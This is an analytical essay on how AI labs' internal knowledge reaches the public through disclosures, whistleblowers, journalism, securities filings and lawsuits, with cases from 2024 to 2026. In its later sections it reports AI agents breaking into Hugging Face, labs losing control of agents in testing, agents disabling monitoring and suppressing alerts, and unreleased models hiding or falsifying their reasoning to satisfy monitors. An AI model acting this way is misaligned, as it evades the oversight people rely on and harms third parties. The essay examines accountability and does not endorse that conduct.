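Critics then questioned the calculation. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that part of the jump may be OpenAI catching up after a delay, in which case the new pace may not last. OpenAI was widely reported to have had trouble scaling up its pretraining for about two years, and its president described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw thinks METR should have included this possibility. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby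 Ord suspected the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small sample of text.

Loss also misses everything a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) measured the effect on models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on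 perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

Broader measures of capability don't show the same sharp break in 2026. METR hypothesized on 5 December that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Free inquiry worked here roughly as its supporters hope. A company published data, outsiders analysed it, and other outsiders found weaknesses in the analysis, all in about two weeks. But the test text comes from OpenAI's private code, so nobody else can repeat the measurement to check it.

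In response to OpenAI's release, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures, and Anthropic did so on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) presented Anthropic's loss curve, noted that labs rarely share such data, and raised objections to using loss as a limit. According to Lorica, two of these objections were that labs would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

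Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, an AI policy lawyer, who suspected, without inside information, that the material Anthropic had redacted from METR's November assessment included loss figures. If he was right, Anthropic published in December what it had considered too sensitive a month earlier, and the main change in between was that a competitor had published first. In the meantime, people trying to check METR's assessment had much less information. dprkay redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models in several ways and had to guess which unnamed model was which.

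### What investors are told

US securities law requires listed companies to publish audited accounts, major contracts, executives' pay and dealings with insiders, but private labs generally don't have to. In *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, dornamoini explains that a private company's duty to report depends largely on how many shareholders it has. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, a company with more than $10 million in assets must register when it has 2,000 shareholders of record, or 500 who don't qualify as wealthy or professional investors. The JOBS Act of 2012 raised the threshold to these numbers, and most employees' shares don't count toward them. A lab with 200 institutional owners could therefore be worth $500 billion without having to register. dornamoini proposes adding triggers based on a company's size, such as its valuation or revenue.

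A listed company has to file annual and quarterly reports, and prompt notices of certain important events. *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2025) proposes that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces these rules, also define which AI incidents a company must report, including systemic model failures, major outages and significant changes to safety guardrails. Listing alone doesn't guarantee useful information about AI. Google's and Meta's labs already belong to listed companies, and Strauss and O'Reilly complain that such companies disclose "only platitudes".

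Anthropic made a more informative disclosure while preparing to go public. Before a company first sells shares to the public, it files a registration statement called an S-1, and investors can sue over important false statements in it. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI speeding up AI progress, which is met if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. In an amended S-1 on 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met this threshold. It based this judgment on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

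Strauss and O'Reilly had argued a year earlier that filings should cover commercial risks and leave out stories about runaway superintelligence. Anthropic's filing suggests that the two are hard to separate. A company that says it expects AI to accelerate its own research is telling investors about its growth prospects and the public about one of safety researchers' main worries.

The statement gives the public a conclusion with legal weight, which system cards usually lack, but much less of the evidence for it. Readers learn that Anthropic expects a large acceleration, but they can't test that forecast without knowing what the company's unreleased models can do or how its staff use them.

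Disclosure under securities law also depends on whether a fact is material, meaning roughly that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Harm to other people matters mainly through its effect on the company. Suppose the agents of a lab worth $2 trillion break into a small business and cause $5 million of damage, which is 0.00025% of the lab's value. The lab might still report the break-in because of the harm to its reputation or the prospect of regulation. If it caught the agents just before they got out, it would have even less reason to tell investors, although safety researchers would learn almost as much from the incident.

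Investors may not object to the same things as the public, either. Someone deciding whether to buy shares in Anthropic could welcome the news that AI is about to speed up the company's research. dornamoini, who wants all the frontier labs to file reports, accepts that securities law is "the wrong tool" for regulating AI safety.

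## What journalists and employees have brought to light

Employees who talk to reporters have disclosed much that labs leave out of their system cards and securities filings. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin group that supports such employees, keeps a list of these disclosures. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* covers sixteen cases from March 2025 to February 2026, more than the number of named whistleblowers the group had documented over nearly a decade. Some cases rested on a single person and others on more than thirty. Most became public through the press.

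Reporters can best support their claims when they have a document. In August 2025 Reuters described a 200-page internal rulebook at Meta that allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's legal and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. AIWI attributes the disclosure to one anonymous employee. A single source was enough because Meta confirmed that the document was real and readers could judge the rules for themselves. Reporters need more sources when they don't have a document. Eight people told the Financial Times in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the safety testing of its flagship models from months to days, but readers have to trust the newspaper's judgment of sources they can't identify.

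### What holds employees back

For years OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox in May 2024. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her finding that even admitting the agreement existed would violate it. This clearly fails Thompson's test for legitimate secrets, since the rule requiring silence was itself secret.

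The terms became public because one researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign them. AIWI estimates that the shares he risked were worth about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. Few people would risk that much to keep the right to criticize a former employer.

OpenAI's leaders said they hadn't known. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, admitted in a leaked message that the provision dated from 2019 but said his team had caught it only about a month earlier (Vox, quoted by the blogger Hasnain). Vox then published a separation letter with Kwon's signature that spelled out the requirement. Business Insider reported that in April 2023 Sam Altman had signed the incorporation papers for the company that handles OpenAI's equity. A signature doesn't prove that an executive read every clause, but Mowshowitz (2024) points out in *OpenAI Fallout* that OpenAI claimed to have noticed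 the problem in February 2024 and was still using the language on 29 April.

He also describes how OpenAI pressured people to sign. It gave some of them seven days, although their original contracts allowed sixty, and discouraged at least one from taking time to consult a lawyer. When employees objected to the threat to cancel their shares, the company threatened instead to exclude them from future share sales. Shares in a private company are hard to sell any other way, so a former employee with valuable shares could still depend on OpenAI for the chance to sell them.

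On 23 May 2024, about a week after the first Vox story, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel anyone's earned shares. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its exit paperwork and released former employees from it unless the promise had been mutual. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had not said it would give up control over share sales.

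Ordinary confidentiality agreements remained. In June 2024 thirteen current and former AI workers, eleven of them from OpenAI, published a letter asking for a right to warn the public about AI risks. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found their accusations thin and suggested that the signers' confidentiality agreements kept them from saying more. Such agreements can let a lab truthfully reply that its critics have offered no specifics.

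Anonymity helps sources, but labs look for leakers. AIWI recounts a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents. The team gave it news articles, and it compared them with the company's files to work out who had access to the leaked information. A company that holds dangerous secrets needs a way to find thieves, but the same tool can also identify whistleblowers. The tool probably also makes reporters warier of quoting documents word for word, which leaves readers with less to check. Many sources for Transformer's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, a 2026 profile of OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation.

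### What whistleblower law covers

Several US federal laws protect people who report wrongdoing to the government. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does not let companies stop anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a person reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders.

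Whistleblowers relied on these laws in 2024 when they asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*. Anthropic has now gone public, so an employee who believed it had deceived investors about how fast AI was speeding up its research could invoke Sarbanes-Oxley, but an engineer who only thought that a lawful training run was dangerous could not. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, calls this gap severe. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan Senate bill from May 2025, would extend federal protection to warnings about AI safety.

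California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further than federal law. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee, or use a contract to silence her, for reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. She must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

1. The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines this roughly as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.
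2. The company has broken the law's own requirements, which include following the safety framework it has published.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation.

The engineer in the earlier example sees her lab switch off a monitor it had promised to run. If her job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents, SB 53 protects her when she tells the attorney general, because the lab has broken its published framework. That protection doesn't cover telling a newspaper. If the lab first removes the monitor from its framework, it has broken no promise, so to be protected she would have to show that she reasonably feared a catastrophe.

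SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. This excludes contractors and may exclude researchers who train models. The law also doesn't protect employees who object to decisions that are lawful and harmful but well short of catastrophic.

The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the act. The directive protects some people who go to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent. But most employees of the leading labs work in the United States.

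Labs have also adopted their own whistleblower policies. The Information reports that OpenAI updated its policy after Anthropic updated its own. Both companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these laws could expose trade secrets. When AIWI asked AI companies to publish their policies, one sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

### Five exposures and their effects

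The table compares five cases in which the press revealed something about a lab. Only two have a starting date firm enough to measure how long the public waited to find out.

| Case | Known inside | Public | Who revealed it | What changed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit terms | In use from 2019; executives say they noticed in early 2024 | May 2024 | A researcher who refused to sign, and documents leaked to Vox | OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former staff | About 5 years, or 1 to 3 months by OpenAI's accounts |
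| OpenAI's shorter safety tests | No date given | April 2025 | Eight people, to the Financial Times | Apparently nothing at OpenAI | Unknown |
| Meta's chatbot rules | No date given | August 2025 | An anonymous employee, through Reuters | Meta revised the rules and its policies for teenagers | Unknown |
| The Tumbler Ridge account | June 2025 | February 2026 | The Wall Street Journal | OpenAI promised to change how it refers users to police | About 8 months |
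| Fears about unreleased models | No date given | November 2026 | More than two dozen sources, to Axios | Nothing known so far | Unknown |

OpenAI dropped its exit terms without an order from any court or regulator, which supports Luban's view that publicity can partly serve as a remedy. The pressure was stronger because the people most offended were the company's own staff, whom it needed to keep.

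The Tumbler Ridge case is less encouraging. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a user in British Columbia who had described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the case, and some urged senior managers to call the police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The company banned the account but decided that it didn't meet the threshold for contacting the police, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious harm. The user opened a second account, and on 10 February 2026 she killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting, and the public learned of the June discussion from the Wall Street Journal ten days later.

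Canadian ministers summoned the company within days. In a letter of 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that OpenAI would now refer such an account to the police. She promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. She also wrote that OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria with the help of outside experts "several months ago", so the press did not prompt that change. If the new criteria were in place before the shooting, OpenAI doesn't seem to have applied them to accounts it had already reviewed. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister soon asked OpenAI to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year, evidently because he wanted the new criteria applied to past cases.

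People still dispute what happened inside OpenAI. Lawsuits filed in September allege that public relations officials overruled the safety team, which OpenAI flatly denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia is also suing, and alleges that the company never delivered the promised reforms (Tech Times UK, 2026, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*). Some of the chats became public only in September, about fifteen months after OpenAI's staff had read them, and the journalist who revealed them was still waiting for answers from the company (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

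A leak to reporters in June 2025 might have saved lives, but it is hard to support employees giving reporters users' private conversations. The information should have gone to the police. SB 53 would probably not have protected an employee who called the police against the company's wishes, because Canadian police aren't among the authorities it lists and the danger fell below the law's threshold.

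The story about shorter safety tests seems to have changed nothing at OpenAI. One tester said testers had found some dangerous abilities only two months into an earlier round of testing, so a test lasting days could miss them. The sources also said OpenAI had tested earlier versions of its models, not the ones it released. METR, which had tested models for the company, corroborated the account. AIWI lists a debate about OpenAI's safety framework and some attention from Congress as the results, but no change in the testing. A WIRED report from December 2025 that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms also seems to have changed nothing there. At least two researchers had quit, and AIWI records only more bad publicity as a result of the report.

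### Open letters and a resignation

Employees also speak publicly, though usually about what they believe rather than what their company has done. Early in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI staff asked their employers to resist military pressure for looser limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The largest such statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came on 28 July. It warns that labs believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools that a slowdown would need, but it doesn't ask for a slowdown now.

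A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day has 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. The total passed 1,200 within a day, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, almost a quarter of the signatories on the saved list withheld their names from a statement their bosses were signing. Some may just have valued their privacy, but people who won't openly sign a mild request are unlikely to criticise a particular decision.

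Jacob Coxon spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he joined hoping for a more cautious approach. On 8 September he announced that he was leaving the industry and publicly accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026) reports. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

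*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger's reply is probably more informative than Coxon's resignation, because Hubinger was staying and had less reason to exaggerate. But neither man pointed to a decision that an outsider could examine and ask the company to reverse.

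### What reporters can and cannot explain

Reporters do best with conduct that readers can judge without training. Anyone can see what is wrong with threatening to take back people's pay or letting a chatbot flirt with a child. The police referral was harder to judge, because a company that reports every violent fantasy will wrongly send officers to many homes, but newspaper readers can still follow the argument and form a view.

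A number is more useful when readers have something obvious to compare it with. AIWI cites a Business Insider report that xAI filed no reports with the US clearing house for child exploitation in 2024, a year in which other companies filed about 67,000 reports related to AI. A drop in testing time from "months to days" is just as easy to understand, but its effect on safety is harder to judge. A lab can reply that automated tests take less time, and readers can't tell whether this is an excuse unless they know which tests the lab ran and what those tests missed.

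The November Axios story shows how much harder it is to report on a model that nobody outside the company can use. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources. They told her that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, that many employees no longer thought the unreleased models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to train new ones at all. Some said the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

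If that is right, it is among the most important facts the press has reported about AI. But a reader can't tell how often the models did this, in what tests, or whether the researchers misread the results. The companies' replies are as hard to check as the accusations. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

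Reporters can disclose a technical dispute, but someone with access has to settle it. A legislator who had read the story could ask both companies how often their monitors had caught a model disguising its reasoning, and an evaluator could ask for the transcripts.

Technical claims are easier to check when the model is public. In 2025 anonymous Meta engineers said the company had submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a public ranking instead of the version people could download. Outsiders could compare the two versions instead of relying on the engineers' account.

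### Failures that never leaked

AIWI's *Case Studies* reports that all six of its named whistleblower cases had some effect on the company, but it counts greater public scrutiny as an effect, and almost any published story brings that. Its list of consequences from anonymous disclosures is also generous. It includes a French police raid on xAI's offices days after a critical Washington Post article, although the police had probably been planning the raid before the article appeared.

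More basically, AIWI can count only disclosures that somebody made. Suppose, with invented numbers, that labs made 100 serious errors, employees exposed 20, and the labs then fixed 15 of those. A list of exposures would show a success rate of 75%, but exposure would have led to fixes for only 15% of all the errors. The intervals in the table have the same bias, because the table omits anything still secret, even if it has been secret for ten years.

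Biologists face a similar difficulty when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A researcher could try this with labs' errors if she had a second source, such as documents released through lawsuits. Say reporters had found 20 errors, the lawsuits had found 30, and 6 were on both lists. Reporters would have caught 6 of the 30, or one in five, so 20 would be about a fifth of the total:

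20 × 30 ÷ 6 = 100

The method assumes that the two sources work independently. But lawyers often sue over what they read in newspapers, so the lists overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate is too low. The method would also miss technical errors that neither a reporter nor a lawyer would recognise.

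## What courts can force into the open and order changed

A lawsuit can bring out facts that no employee has leaked. In discovery, each side can compel the other to hand over documents and can question witnesses under oath. In May 2026, jurors in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI in Oakland watched a recorded deposition of Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she testified that Sam Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Murati left OpenAI in September 2024, so the public learned of this at least nineteen months after it happened.

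### Getting into a company's files

To have standing to sue in a US federal court, a person must have suffered a concrete injury, or face one soon, that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. State attorneys general who sue in their own states' courts don't have to show an injury of their own. The Florida Attorney General, who sued OpenAI and Altman in June, relied on the office's authority to enforce state law in the public interest.

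A federal plaintiff must also set out enough facts to make her claim plausible before she gets discovery, a rule the Supreme Court tightened in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). This favours people who already have some evidence. The New York Times, for example, could prompt ChatGPT until it reproduced the paper's articles. Someone who only suspects that a lab skipped a safety test has to make a plausible case without the documents that would prove it.

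Once discovery begins, a party can demand anything relevant to the claims that isn't privileged, as long as the burden is proportionate. Privilege mainly protects confidential communication with lawyers, which gives companies a reason to route awkward reviews through their lawyers. A company also has to keep evidence once it expects a lawsuit. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that, about two weeks after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in, 15 state attorneys general directed it to preserve everything "relating in any way" to the intrusion. Attorneys general can also demand documents before they sue. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced one such subpoena in August.

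In the New York Times' case, discovery changed how a frontier lab handled its data long before any trial. The paper sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training AI on its articles without permission, and its lawyers wanted users' chats to see how often ChatGPT repeated its articles. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to stop deleting chats, even ones that users had asked it to delete, and the order lasted until September. The court later told OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI fairly objected that this invaded the privacy of people who had nothing to do with the case, but it lost.

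Discovery works less well when lawyers don't know what to ask for. In July 2026 the Times and other news organisations asked the judge to penalise OpenAI. They accused it of deleting chat logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's answers for their articles, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. If their accusation is true, well-funded lawyers backed by a federal court spent two years unaware of tools that would have answered some of their main questions.

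Most material produced in discovery stays out of public view. Judges routinely approve protective orders, which restrict confidential documents to the lawyers, their experts and a few others, and trade secrets usually get the tightest restrictions. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped a newspaper from publishing what it had learned through discovery in its own case. So lawyers for the New York Times may have read OpenAI documents that the paper's reporters cannot see.

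The public usually gets a document only when one side files it as evidence and the judge won't keep it sealed. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*, describes a batch of emails released in September 2026, 33 months after the Times sued. In one message, the head of ChatGPT wrote that publishers face an "existential threat" from AI products that are "largely substitutive". The message helps the Times's case and shows the public what OpenAI privately expected its product to do to newspapers.

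Settlement can end the process at any point. In January 2026 Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle several suits by families of teenagers who had died or been harmed. They didn't publish the terms, and no jury heard the evidence. The families had every right to accept, but other parents lost the chance to learn at trial what the companies knew. Even a co-defendant may not see the terms of a settlement. When one of Musk's companies settled with Apple and went on suing OpenAI, the judge refused to show OpenAI the terms, as AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026) reports.

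### Where the main disputes stand

OpenAI has faced more of this litigation than any other frontier lab. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Dispute | Began | Status | Change at OpenAI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times v. OpenAI and Microsoft | December 2023 | Waiting in November for a ruling that could avoid a trial | A temporary halt to deleting chats |
| Musk v. OpenAI | 2024 | Dismissed in May 2026; Musk has announced an appeal | None ordered |
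| Restructuring talks with California and Delaware | 2024 | Agreements reached in October 2025 | The non-profit keeps control, and its safety committee can halt releases |
| Raine v. OpenAI | August 2025 | Joined with similar suits in San Francisco and unresolved | New safeguards, which OpenAI chose itself |
| California v. OpenAI | November 2026 | Newly filed | None yet |

In the Times' case, both sides have asked for summary judgment, which would let the judge decide legal questions without a trial. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) puts the number of works at stake at 10.8 million. The Trump administration sided with OpenAI in September, according to *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (Associated Press, 2026). If OpenAI wins at this stage, its executives may never have to testify in open court.

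Musk's suit reached a jury. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman of turning a charity to which he had given $38 million into a business for their own benefit. The three-week trial made emails, text messages and diary entries public, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Brockman revealed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Two former directors described the doubts about Altman's truthfulness that preceded his dismissal in 2023. The board had explained the dismissal only vaguely at the time.

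The jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, dismissed his claims. The Decoder (2026) notes that the jurors answered only the questions about the deadline and did not rule on the allegations. Musk's appeal looks difficult because appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact. Fortune (2026) also quotes Gonzalez Rogers saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported this jury's finding.

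She had also kept AI's dangers out of the case. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. She was right, since Musk's claims concerned a charity's promises. But as a result, facts about safety came out only if they bore on those promises or on a witness's honesty, as those from Murati did.

The trial also came too late to affect OpenAI's decision to restructure. Musk had asked Gonzalez Rogers to block the restructuring until the trial. She refused in March 2025 and offered an early trial instead. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, six months before the jury sat.

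### Money, and a bargain with two states

Damages can be large when the victims are easy to count. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files but kept its models.

A claim for damages can also push a company to act long before a judgment. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI on 26 August for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product. OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve the same day, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). It introduced parental controls about a month later. Hawley and Teachout would expect this from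 a company that fears liability, though the news coverage probably mattered as much. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a November filing, it said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

The Raines' case has moved slowly. In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 such suits and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's summary of the order, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By August the new judge had approved the plaintiffs' team of lawyers. Four more families or individuals sued in October. On 1 December, 15 months after the Raines filed, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. Coordination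 spares each family from fighting separately for the same documents, but it makes the Raines' progress depend on the other cases.

The biggest change any outsider has won at OpenAI came from a negotiation. OpenAI was a Delaware non-profit based in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charities, so either could have gone to court to block its restructuring. Under the terms they won with this leverage, the non-profit still controls the business, and directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety questions. A safety committee of the non-profit's board can halt the release of a model. California's agreement is binding, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico.

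Two public officials obtained, without a trial, something close to the stopping power that Rosenbacke and colleagues want, but they gave it to people inside OpenAI. The power also covers releases, and OpenAI never planned to release the prototype that broke into Hugging Face. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit the agreement because of what Musk's trial was revealing, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Musk lost, but others can still use the evidence from his trial.

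### California sues over an experiment

On 16 November 2026, 174 days after OpenAI's staff first saw its agents misbehaving, California Attorney General Bonta sued the company. The suit is central here because it challenges decisions made during development, such as removing a model's safeguards for a test and failing to watch the test closely. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that talk of rogue AI hides a simple failure of oversight and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replies that Bonta has singled it out over a problem that every major lab has found. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes the company's spokesperson as saying that it takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with Bonta's office.

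Bonta alleges that, during his investigation, OpenAI told his office about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents in testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. The allegation is probably close to right, because OpenAI could easily refute it if it were false, although the two sides may disagree about what counts as losing control.

Investigators apparently got little beyond the count. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Bonta's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, "a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A company can resist a subpoena by objecting or answering narrowly, and the investigator must then ask a judge to enforce it. Bonta served his on 30 September and sued less than seven weeks later. He can now also use discovery, and a judge can settle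 disputes over what OpenAI must produce.

Much of his other evidence comes from OpenAI. Boone reports that he cites the company's October finding that agents it used internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. The finding is troubling, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it. If courts punish OpenAI based partly on its own reports, other labs may write fewer of them. A legislature could reduce that temptation by requiring the reports.

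The fines could be trivial. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the penalty as $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and there are two defendants. If a judge counted each of the 80 incidents once, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which is nothing to a company worth $852 billion in May. The judge could instead count a violation for every customer whom OpenAI misled, and the total might then run to billions.

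Bonta also wants OpenAI's profits from the alleged violations and an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. An injunction could make OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts compulsory, and a judge could fine OpenAI for contempt of court if it broke the rule. She could also appoint an independent monitor to check compliance, since she would have trouble judging the alerts herself.

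*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more state attorneys general filed coordinated suits on 14 October. The suits mostly accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe when it endangered children and other users, but Iowa adds a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents. With Florida's case, nine state courts may consider many of the same claims. OpenAI would need to win in all of them to avoid liability, and any document one judge unseals is available to all the other plaintiffs.

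### Companies that sue to keep their secrets

Courts can also protect a lab from scrutiny. Under the First Amendment, the US government generally can't force people or companies to speak. It can make sellers disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell, as on a food label, if the burden is modest. But when a law makes a company give its opinion on a contested subject, judges usually apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass.

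The outcome of *X Corp. v. Bonta* depended on this difference. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report to the state how they defined and moderated content such as hate speech and disinformation. Musk's company X sued in September 2023. A trial judge declined to suspend the law, but in September 2024 the federal appeals court for the region ruled that these requirements probably compelled X to express opinions on controversial subjects. California settled in February 2025, agreeing not to enforce those requirements and paying about $345,000 towards X's legal costs.

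A few weeks earlier, the same appeals court issued a ruling that may matter more to AI labs. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a rule that required online services to assess the risks they posed to children, even though the assessments would have gone to the attorney general in confidence. A law that requires a lab to write a risk report likewise requires the company to give its judgment of a danger. The state could answer that whether a model helps people make a pathogen is a fact about a product, not a matter of opinion like "hate speech". I expect that answer to work better for test results than for forecasts.

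A company can also argue that a disclosure law takes its property. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property. But a company that hands over data knowing that the government may publish it can't reasonably expect secrecy, so its claim is much weaker. Tobacco companies won on the property argument in 2002, when a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each brand of cigarette.

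xAI used both arguments against California's training-data law, which since January 2026 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they trained on. The summary must cover where the data came from and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued in the last days of 2025. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had described its secrets too vaguely to show that it would lose any. The ruling is preliminary, so xAI could still win. The law's modest demands helped California here. A summary gives away few secrets, but it also gives critics less to work with than the full list of sources would.

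### Forty years of tobacco

The tobacco litigation is the strongest evidence both that courts can expose what a company knows and that they can be far too slow. In January 1954 the cigarette companies promised in newspaper advertisements to cooperate with public health authorities. Smokers began suing that year. In 1963 the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, one of those companies, wrote in a private memo, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug." The public didn't see the memo until 1994.

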